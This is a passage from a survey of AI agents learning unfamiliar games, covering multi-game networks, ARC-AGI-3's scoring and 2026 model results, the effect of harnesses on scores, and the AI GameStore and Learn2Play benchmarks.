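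Fifty million frames is nearly ten days of continuous play. The people in Blüml and colleagues' study needed no retraining, but they had a lifetime of experience with moving objects, which the agents lacked. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle, because an agent in JAXtari can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. This speed helps only if the developer knows the game has changed and has a fast simulator of the changed version.

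### One network for many games

In 2022 two teams trained single networks to play many Atari games. One of these networks, DeepMind's Gato (*A Generalist Agent*), learned by imitating recordings of specialist agents. It used the same weights for 604 tasks, including Atari, simulated robots and navigation, and could also caption pictures and chat. It matched or beat average human scores on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51.

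Gato has a much better claim than DQN to be a general agent. To test it on new tasks, Reed and colleagues trained a smaller version with four tasks held out, then fine-tuned it on examples of each. The earlier training helped with a simulated balancing task and a robot assembly task. It did not help with Boxing, the only Atari game among the four, where a network trained from scratch seemed to do better. The team suspects that Boxing looks too different from the training data.

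Lee and colleagues had more success. Their Multi-Game Decision Transformer works somewhat like a language model. Given recent screens, it predicts how many more points the player will earn and then the next move. Its training data came from DQN agents at every stage of learning, including very bad ones, so the researchers biased its predictions towards high scores when it played. With the best and worst quarters of the scores excluded, one network averaged 126% of human level across 41 games, but networks trained on single games still did better.

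The team had left five games out of training: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. It fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each, using a million recorded steps, 1% of the data available for each training game. These copies did better than networks pretrained in other ways. A network trained from scratch on the same million steps did worse than all the pretrained ones, including one that used the same learning method. This is good evidence that experience of other games speeds up learning. But fine-tuning still produced five specialised copies, and Lee and colleagues left open whether the network could play a new game without it.

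Some later agents play new games without fine-tuning. *REGENT* (2024) describes an agent that looks up relevant examples while it plays and can adapt to a new Atari game using 10,000 recorded steps, with no change to its network. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a test in browser games. A small model learned two or three games from programs with hand-written rules, then completed the first task of two unseen games in 26 and 24 of 30 runs. The alternatives completed these tasks in at most 19 and 12 runs. *NitroGen* (2026) found that training on many commercial games made it easier to fine-tune an agent on a game left out of that training, although the benefit depended on the type of game.

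### Language models on Atari in 2026

Language models that accept images can try Atari games without being trained on each one. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran several of these models on 20 games. The software gives the model the rules, the latest frames and a short history, then pauses while the model chooses up to ten actions. Each run covers 30 seconds of play.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the language models, and random play ranked near the bottom. But models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some got stuck repeating earlier sequences of actions. Agents trained separately on individual games were available for 16 of the 20 games, and they ranked first on 14 of those.

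The setting may have favoured the specialists, because Fu and colleagues turned sticky actions off. Newer language models than those tested were also available by the time the results appeared in November 2026. Even so, one finished model played all 20 games, whereas DQN and Agent57 train a separate agent for each game. The games were hardly new to the model, since people have written about Atari for decades and the prompt explained the rules.

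## ARC-AGI-3: unexplained games, public and withheld

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation's own studio of game designers built 135 games for it. Unlike the Atari games, these are new, and nobody explains them to the player. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March 2026, when the foundation published 25 of the games and withheld the rest.

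### One game as the agent meets it

An agent that starts the game FT09 receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It is told which level it is on and which actions are legal, but not what the coloured shapes are or how to finish the level. Suppose it clicks on a square tile twice, and the tile changes colour each time. Nothing else happens, so the agent has to form a theory about which colours the tiles should have.

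In FT09, small patterned tiles give the solution by showing which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*). Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. Of the ten people who tried the game in the foundation's tests, four finished it and two did not complete any level.

Other games offer up to five keys, an undo action and clicking. The game waits for each action, so an agent can think for as long as it likes. Under the design rules in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game may rely on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but not on letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with at most half the code that two separate programs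 would need.

This is harder than the pirate version of Ferry, where the player at least knows the aim is to deliver passengers, and harder than XLand, where DeepMind's agent received its goal at the start.

ARC Prize splits the 110 withheld games into two sets of 55. It uses the semi-private set to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak, and keeps the fully private set for its prize competition. Both sets are harder than the public games and, by design, share few rules with them.

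ARC Prize chose this arrangement because it believes leading models had trained, intentionally or not, on puzzles like the static ones in its two earlier benchmarks. A language model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results millions of times. The foundation's evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly interpreted the number 3 as green, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or the benchmark's name.

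### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores combine how many levels an agent completes with how few actions it needs. The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines it in three steps:

1. level score = (human baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15, or 0 if the agent does not complete the level
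2. game score = the average of the level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on
3. total score = the average of the game scores

Here is an invented game with four levels (real ones have at least six):

| Level | Human baseline | Agent | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 actions | 5 actions | 1.15 (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
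| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.9 and the weights to 10, so the agent scores 39%. Another rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6 out of 10, so the agent could not have scored above 60% however fast it completed the first three levels.

Because the ratio is squared, an agent that completed every level of every game with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%. A low RHAE can therefore mean that an agent learns slowly rather than not at all.

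The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck do not affect it. A score of 100% means matching a typical successful player on every level, which most people do not do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 first-time plays of the public games by members of the public, who finished the game in 145 of them (42%). Only two of the 14 people who tried the game BP35 finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

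When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. A forum critic, momom2, calls the contrast between "100%" for people and "under 1%" for AI close to p-hacking, because the metric rewards whatever the successful humans did and heavily penalises anything slower. The complaint about the slogan is reasonable, but harsh scoring does not explain the first AI results. Official runs stop after five times the baseline number of actions, and a level completed at that limit still scores 4%. A model with a total of 0.5% can therefore have completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

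### Withheld games, March to September 2026

ARC Prize's official scores come from running models on the semi-private games with a deliberately plain harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the language model and returns the model's actions. The standard harness gives the model no tools. The model can write notes to itself in each reply, but loses the private reasoning behind them.

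| Model | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | by July 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the earliest models often identified the effect of a single action correctly but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also mistook the new games for ones they knew from their training data.

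GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, though it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games, so OpenAI suspected that the harness was part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost the record of what it had tried.

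OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

These settings contain no advice about grid games. OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so the improvement is hard to call overfitting to ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI tested them only on public games, after learning that its model had done badly.

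ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra in September dealt with that weakness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter", which also keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
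| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Keeping the reasoning therefore helped on withheld games as well as public ones. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. The adapter also lowered the cost, from $26,098 for the 62.7% run to $18,817 for the 99.9% run, because a model that keeps its conclusions needs fewer actions and less text.

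At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize saw Astra write a game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and use them to track the game and plan.

This is much stronger evidence of a general agent than any result from GVGAI or Atari. One finished system played held-out games without a simulator, retraining or instructions, and learned them about as efficiently as people who succeed at them.

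Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Astra scored higher than that on the harder withheld games with the standard harness. The adapter let Astra use an ability it already had and Sol apparently lacked. But Constantin is right about the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

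### Perfect scores on public games

Developers had reached similar scores on the public games before Astra appeared. Their harnesses did far more than preserve reasoning.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built one that makes a language model write its theory of the game as a program. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen.
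2. The harness replays everything that has happened so far and reports each wrong prediction, so that the model can correct the program.
3. The model chooses a target and has the harness search for a sequence of actions that reaches it in the program, which costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real game differs from the prediction.

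The program is a forward model, like the simulators Gemini wrote for Lehrach and colleagues, but here the language model has to work out the rules from its own play instead of reading them.

The last step, the check, matters when the theory is wrong. In one level of the game LS20, the player has to rotate a symbol and carry it to a goal before its energy runs out. Refuelling stations work only once. Without the check, the agent assumed it could reuse them, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy on the way back to an empty station.

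Zeng and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, along with GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of effort. In the official harness, these four set-ups scored 1.2–20.2% on the public games. In ordinary coding tools, which were not designed for games but let a model keep notes and run code, they scored 45.4–62.3%. In Schema they scored 86.1–99.2%, with Fable 5 the highest. The coding tools raised each score by at least 25 points, and Schema added another 34 to 41.

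NVIDIA developed a coding agent called AVO to speed up software for graphics processors, then connected it to the games with new tools. NVIDIA (2026) reports that AVO, using Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%. *Tycho* (2026), a harness from a team that included Lehmann and Vahdati, reached 100% with both Sol and Opus 5.

The table sets out what changed between pairs of scores:

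| Comparison | Model | Harness | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 7.8%, Astra 62.7% | different | same | same, withheld |
| Astra 62.7%, Astra 98.6% | same | different | same, withheld |
| Sol 13.3%, Sol 38.3% | same | different | same, public |
| Fable 5 58.7%, Fable 5 in Schema 99.2% | same | different | same, public |
| Sol 13.3%, Sol 7.8% | same | same | public, withheld |
| Sol 7.8%, Astra 99.9% | different | different | same, withheld |

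The fifth row comes closest to showing a generalisation gap, but it can't show how much Sol had overfitted, because ARC Prize deliberately made the withheld games harder. NVIDIA describes its result as an improvement from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the withheld games. If NVIDIA used that score, its comparison changes both the harness and the games.

The perfect public scores don't show that the harnesses would do as well on new games. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human play. The serious harnesses don't replay recordings, but their developers could watch them fail on these games and then improve them. *Tycho* tested four ways of organising its agent with Opus 4.8 and chose one by its score on the full public set. It then ran that design on the same games with Sol and Opus 5. These runs show that the design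 works with other models, but they don't test it on other games.

A public score may not even show that the model worked out the rules itself. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes how a weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42% by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is a useful way to share knowledge between agents, but someone who saw only the score might think the weaker model had needed no help.

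ARC Prize tried to show that harnesses do not transfer to new games, but its evidence better supports the claim that transfer is unreliable. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concludes that performance on games the builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. However, TR87 was not one of the three target games, so the harness seems to have transferred to one new game and failed on another. BP35 is also among the hardest public games for people.

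It is also unclear which parts of a harness raise the score. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the program with a prose description, Opus 4.8's score on the ten hardest public games fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) made a similar comparison with two older GPT models at two levels of reasoning effort. Requiring a program changed the score by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points, while a stronger model or more reasoning improved it every time. Schema has other parts that use the program, which may explain the difference, but the disagreement is a reason not to credit any single idea with the high scores.

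### Models that build their own harness

Lehmann and Vahdati measured how well improvements to a harness carry over from some games to others. Without human involvement, each language model built its own harness, observed it playing a few games and revised it.

They split the 25 public games into five for development and 20 held out from the process. There were nine conditions, each a particular model at a particular level of reasoning effort, and three independent attempts in each. This gave 27 lineages, where a lineage is one original harness and its two revisions. Each lineage went through the same stages:

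1. The model received a nearly empty code repository, documentation for the game interface and a fixed set of general coding tools. It wrote a harness that could play without human help.
2. The researchers' software checked that the harness ran on two of the development games. If it crashed, the model had up to ten rounds to repair it.
3. The harness played all five development games. The model then received the code, scores, costs and full records of play, and could change anything or leave the harness as it was.
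4. The new version played the same five games, and the model revised it once more.

The researchers froze all 81 versions and ran each one on all 25 games. The models never received any results from the 20 held-out games.

| Average RHAE | Development games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 26.13 | 24.54 |
| After two revisions | 34.55 | 27.34 |
| Gain | 8.42 | 2.80 |

The revisions helped three times as much on the development games as on the held-out games. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the two gains the harness adaptation gap, and it was 5.62 points (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 9.77).

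A held-out set may simply be harder, so this measure counts only how much the gap between development and held-out scores grew during revision. Development scores were 1.59 points higher at the start and 7.21 points higher at the end, an increase of 5.62 points. Subtracting the initial gap cancels any constant difference in difficulty between the two sets.

The average gain on held-out games may not be real. Its interval runs from −1.44 to 7.35, consistent with anything from slight harm to a useful improvement. Fifteen lineages gained and 12 lost. The evidence for the gap is stronger, though its size is uncertain. The gap stayed positive when the researchers left out any one condition (4.07 to 6.40 points) or any one development game (3.02 to 7.84). When they excluded games interrupted by technical failures, the gap was 4.21 points and its interval just reached zero.

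Individual results are much less reliable than these averages. The researchers ran one finished harness ten times on the 20 held-out games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If every harness varied that much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, twice the average gain. Averaging over 27 lineages would reduce this source of noise to about 1.1 points. A developer who tests two versions of a harness once each can easily mistake luck for a small improvement.

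Some of the changes were too large to be due to chance. When the team repeated the tests on three lineages, one had gained about 31 points and another had lost about 17. The third had barely changed, and the repeats did not show whether it had gained or lost.

Revisions helped one lineage that used Sol and harmed another. In the first, the model detected that its harness was hitting limits on decisions and using its memory badly. It reorganised both, and the held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 at nearly the same cost. In the second, the revisions replaced a continuous chain of responses, which is roughly what OpenAI's two settings preserve, with separate calls and a small memory. The cost fell from $31.39 to $7.18 per game, and the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

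The models could have kept a harness that already worked, but each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore tried using, for each lineage, whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games. This rule kept the original harness in nine lineages and reduced the number of lineages that got worse from 12 to 5. It raised the average held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68).

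So the development scores contained useful information, even though they exaggerated the gains. But the researchers thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, and its advantage over always using the last version is uncertain. The selected versions also cost more to run, at $9.15 per game compared with $7.57.

The study's main weakness is that the 20 held-out games are public. They had no influence on the revisions, but the language models may have encountered them in training, along with recordings and discussions of how to play them, so they are not fully held out in the sense used here. This probably inflates the scores on both sets of games more than it affects the gap between them, because the models could have encountered the development games too. If anything, knowledge of the held-out games would make a revision appear to transfer better than it did.

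Five development games are also very few. Training on more levels reduced overfitting in CoinRun, and a model that could study 50 games might likewise write more general revisions. Nobody has tested this on ARC-AGI-3. Lehmann and Vahdati spent over $18,000 on their experiment, and estimate that running each version ten times would have cost about $145,000.

A strong enough model may need to revise its harness very little. The harnesses that GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6, while those that Opus 5 built and revised averaged 39.95 on the held-out games. Opus 5 could play the games, since it scored 100% in *Tycho*, but it could not build itself a harness good enough to play them reliably.

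### How far the result reaches

OpenAI presented Astra as a model of the "AGI era". ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Buntz reports that ARC Prize called the result a step change in capability but not proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet nevertheless brought forward his forecast for AGI and said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

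In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the model's symbolic descriptions of the games. He has argued for years that AI needs something like this. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks, which often have no clear signal of success.

Withholding games also leaves one kind of overfitting possible. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes preparing an agent for particular public games from preparing it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on thousands of similar invented games. Testing on withheld games would reveal the first kind of preparation but not necessarily the second. All 135 games have a grid, a small set of actions, a sequence of levels and unstated goals, and a developer can prepare an agent for these features without seeing the withheld games. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this,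 but a high score cannot rule it out.

Tests in a different format are more informative on this point. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of text games in which the player sees short strings of symbols and has to discover both the rules and how to win. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra on its 21 public games. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra won 19 with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At medium effort, Schema raised the number of wins from 11 to 19. Astra's ability to discover hidden rules, and Schema's contribution to it, therefore extend beyond coloured grids. These games are also public, though they were only weeks old when Astra played them.

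General rankings differ on how much Astra's other abilities improved. Epoch AI placed Astra first among 268 models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, which tests knowledge, programming and reading comprehension, gave Astra and Sol 61 points each, although Astra had scored eight times as much as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game is a real and fairly broad ability, but a large improvement in it does not guarantee an improvement in everything else. ARC-AGI-3 also does not test whether a model can act in real time, as most commercial video games require.

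## Games made for people: whether current models can pick up an unfamiliar title

Most commercial video games run in real time, have detailed animated graphics and take hours to finish. In early 2026, Togelius and colleagues argued in a position paper that no AI system can pick up an unfamiliar game of this kind the way a person does. The paper appears to be "What can we learn about AGI from game AI?", by Togelius, Graham Todd, Sam Earle and Georgios Yannakakis, which Togelius announced that February on the *Computational Intelligence and Games* mailing list.

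They proposed testing whether a system can play any of the top 100 games on Steam, an online store for PC games, or on Apple's App Store, after only as much playing time as a person would need. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them calling this "a very hard challenge that we are nowhere near solving".

### The argument against each method

NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises the paper's case against the three main methods. Agents that learn by trial and error need millions or billions of simulated plays and can still fail when the colours or positions on the screen change. For example, Atari agents lost most of their score in Space Invaders when the shields moved.

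Planning programs handle a wider range of games, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games cannot provide. YOLOBOT, for example, won half of the GVGAI planning contests but did poorly without the simulator.

Togelius and colleagues think language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, even though the models need neither a simulator nor millions of plays. When a model seems to succeed at a well-known game, it often relies on a harness built for that game and performs much worse without it. On their account, the likely reason is that models train on text, not on sequences of game states and actions. Models also lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over a long period of play.

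According to Popular Science, the paper predicts "almost certain failure" for a language model in a game it has not seen before. This prediction was too strong by September 2026, because GPT-6 Astra had learned ARC-AGI-3's withheld grid games about as efficiently as people do. But those games are small and advance only when the player acts, so Astra's result doesn't settle whether the prediction holds for commercial games.

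The gap in playing time between agents and people is sometimes modest. Popular Science cites research in which an agent driven by curiosity needed about four million keyboard interactions, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours. The agent took roughly four times as long as a person, but far less than the 41 years of play that Agent57 needed for Skiing. However, the agent had to learn the game from nothing, while a person starts with years of experience of objects, doors and other games.

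### Why the top-100 test is hard to run

Language models are usually familiar with popular games because players write guides, post playthroughs and argue about the games online, and much of this ends up in training data. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten commercial video games, but that is weak evidence that it could learn a game nobody had written about. The test requires that the system has not trained on any of the 100 games, and outsiders cannot check this for a commercial model.

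Some popular games have no clear way to win. *Red Dead Redemption*, a Western, has missions that players can complete or fail, but they may spend most of their time living as an outlaw. To score systems on such a game, an evaluator has to choose a goal, and the choice affects which systems do well.

Researchers have therefore built smaller tests that give up some realism for more control. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, converts more than a hundred games from the GVGAI framework into text. Models play without a simulator, and the benchmark measures their win rate, their efficiency and the share of their steps that are meaningful. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius describes language models' results on a game benchmark he had updated for them, apparently this one: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

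*From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) warns that models may have memorised public benchmarks such as GVGAI. It also cites earlier work in which models played known games well but failed when the rules varied. Memorisation would raise scores, so it can't explain the failures Togelius saw.

The text format might explain some of them. It removes the need to recognise pictures, but a model still has to work out where things are. When a grid is written out row by row, vertically adjacent squares are a whole row of characters apart. *GVGAI-LLM* also appeared in August 2025, more than a year before Astra, so its original results cannot establish what the newest models can do.

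### One hundred popular games, rebuilt

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, came closer to the top-100 test. They started with the 100 most popular games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries and added 500 independent games from Steam. They then kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.

A language model then judged which of these would suit the test. A game had to be playable within a few minutes, produce a numerical score, work as a small browser program and require little specialist knowledge, which ruled out poker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each of the 100 chosen games from a description. Automated tests caught bugs, and team members played each version and asked for changes until it worked well. Each game took about half an hour to make.

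Rebuilding the games avoids copyright problems, gives every game keyboard controls and lets the software pause play. The rebuilt games still resemble the originals. People rated the similarity in mechanics between a rebuilt game and its source at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

That resemblance makes the games less new than they seem. The team published 10 and withheld the other 90, so a model cannot have trained on the code of those 90. But a model that has read about the original game may already know most of the rules. The people in the study may have played the original too, so the resemblance does not obviously favour either side.

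Ying and colleagues argue that the games people make for one another are a good sample of the activities human intelligence is for, since games are miniature versions of real activities. Legg and Hutter's measure weights environments by simplicity, and nobody would enjoy most of the environments it counts. Ying's team instead wants to weight games by how likely people are to create and share them.

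This choice biases the suite towards whatever comes naturally to people. Togelius and colleagues say that good games are tailored to human intuition and common sense. A system could therefore do badly because it lacks human habits, even if it learns quickly in other settings. This bias is reasonable for testing whether a system could replace a person in a world built for people, but it limits what the suite can show about intelligence in general.

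### What a score of 8.5% means

The team recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes each. It compared them with seven models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model played every game three times, also for two minutes of game time.

The best model scored 8.5, where 100 is the median human score, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. The researchers calculated the score in two steps:

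1. score on one game = 100 × model's points ÷ median human points, with anything below 1 raised to 1 and anything above 10,000 lowered to 10,000
2. total score = the geometric mean of the 100 game scores (multiply them all together and take the 100th root)

A geometric mean stops a huge score in one game from hiding failures elsewhere, as MuZero's results in Beam Rider did in the Atari average. But it also punishes failures severely. Here are some invented models, each of which scores only 1 on 35 games:

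| Score on the other 65 games | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 32.9 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 65.4 | 20.0 |

The last model matches the median person on nearly two thirds of the games and still gets a total of 20. Lowering the minimum score from 1 to 0.1 would also reduce the first model's total from 8.1 to 3.6 without any change in how it played.

The actual results were close to the first row. The models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games and 10–30% on most of the others, and they beat the median person on a handful of easy games. Few games produced a score near 8.5.

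This pattern of failures is evidence against generality, much like that of the GVGAI agents, which consistently won some games and consistently lost others. But the evidence is dated, since all seven models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3's withheld games during 2026 is possible here, although the games in *AI GameStore* are more demanding.

### Speed, sight and memory

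A model can score low on a video game for reasons that have little to do with learning the game. It may misread the picture, react too late or lose track of what happened earlier. *AI GameStore* provides some evidence about each of these problems.

Its harness pauses the game after every second of play. The model receives a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and its own notes. It then plans the next second of play as five steps of 0.2 seconds each. In a real-time version of Ferry, if a log changed direction just after the game resumed, the boat would stay on its planned course until the next pause, while a person playing at 60 frames per second could steer away.

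The pauses also help the models by giving them unlimited time to think. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to get through two minutes of play, and they would have done much worse without the pauses.

Ying and colleagues checked whether slow reactions explained the gap by looking at games that demand little coordination in space and time, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. The models did about as badly on these as on the whole suite. This suggests that speed was not the main problem, but it doesn't show how much speed mattered in the faster games. Puzzles usually require more planning than action games, so the models might have lost points to poor planning in puzzles and to slow reactions in action games. A cleaner test would run the same games with a pause every tenth of a second.

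Three annotators also rated how heavily each game relied on seven abilities, including visual processing, memory, planning and "world model learning" (working out how the game behaves). Models did worst on games that relied heavily on memory, planning and world model learning. They approached human scores only on games that relied heavily on just one ability, and their scores dropped sharply as the number of such abilities rose.

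Visual processing was not among the models' weakest areas, but the suite presents every game as screenshots, so the comparison can't show how the models would do with perfect vision. The ratings also describe what the games demand of a person, so a game rated as visually easy may still be hard for a model to see.

The memory result also depends on the harness. The models' only record of what they had learned was a set of notes and the most recent screenshots. Some of the apparent memory weakness might disappear with the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

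Two minutes is also too short to test the position paper's central claim, which is about learning over hours. Each person played each game only once, so a player who starts slowly but improves steadily would look no better than one who never improves.

### Learning over repeated attempts

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of improvement directly with 20 text games they designed. The games have hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In an office game, for instance, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. The player receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to discover the rest.

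The games are played in text, which removes most of the difficulties with sight and speed. They wait for each action and list the valid ones. Their rules are new, so they are much closer than *AI GameStore* to being held-out games for a language model, although they are not commercial titles.

Models played most games five times in a row and the five hardest games ten times, with three independent runs of each. They used OpenCode, a general coding tool that lets a model run programs and keep files. The researchers recorded each player's peak score, its average over all attempts and its gain. In a five-attempt game, the gain is

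gain = average of last two scores − average of first two scores

and in a ten-attempt game it uses the last three and first three. A player who scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 has a peak of 70, an average of 46 and a gain of 40. These are some of the results:

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
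| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The other models were Gemini 3.5 Flash (peak 72.0), Kimi K3 (68.5), Gemini 3.7 Flash (58.3), Claude Sonnet 5 (55.9) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (54.2).

The best human player reached a higher peak than any model, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but they chose the top human players by peak score. Opus 5.5, Astra and, narrowly, Opus 5 had higher average scores than the best person, and the two strongest models had higher peaks than the top five people together. The weighting also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the five hardest games count three times as much as the others and the researchers picked them after watching AI agents struggle.

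The human players tried more varied sequences of actions than the models did, repeated themselves less and recovered more often after a setback. The models tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked.

Astra leads Opus 5 by only two points here, but it scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3's withheld grid games with ARC Prize's standard harness. Opus 5 may be better at learning from text than from grids, or ARC-AGI-3's squared penalty for extra actions may exaggerate the difference between the models.

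### What the models need in order to learn

Li and colleagues also changed what Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could carry from one attempt to the next:

| What the player keeps | Opus 5 average | Opus 5 gain | Kimi K3 average | Kimi K3 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6 | −5.1 | 31.9 | 0.3 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | 48.2 | 11.4 | 48.0 | 16.9 |
| Short lessons written after each attempt | 48.8 | 11.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 |
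| Files and tools in OpenCode | 53.8 | 21.3 | 50.2 | 17.1 |

Neither model improved without memory of earlier attempts. This supports the position paper's claim that a language model has no mechanism of its own for accumulating knowledge over many plays. But a plain record of past attempts provided such a mechanism, and OpenCode, a general coding tool, worked even better. OpenCode contains no advice about how to play the game, so it is not the kind of game-specific harness that Togelius and colleagues object to.

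The −5.1 in the first row also suggests that the gains are imprecise. A player with no memory should have a gain of about zero, so a difference of five points may be due to luck or to harder material in the later attempts. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is about that size.

The researchers suggest that complete records can work better than summaries because a model can return to the evidence when its first theory is wrong. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one method turned a single failure into a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. But complete records clearly beat written lessons only for Kimi K3. For Opus 5, the two were nearly equal, and EvoTest, a method that rewrites its own instructions, averaged higher than either, at 51.3.

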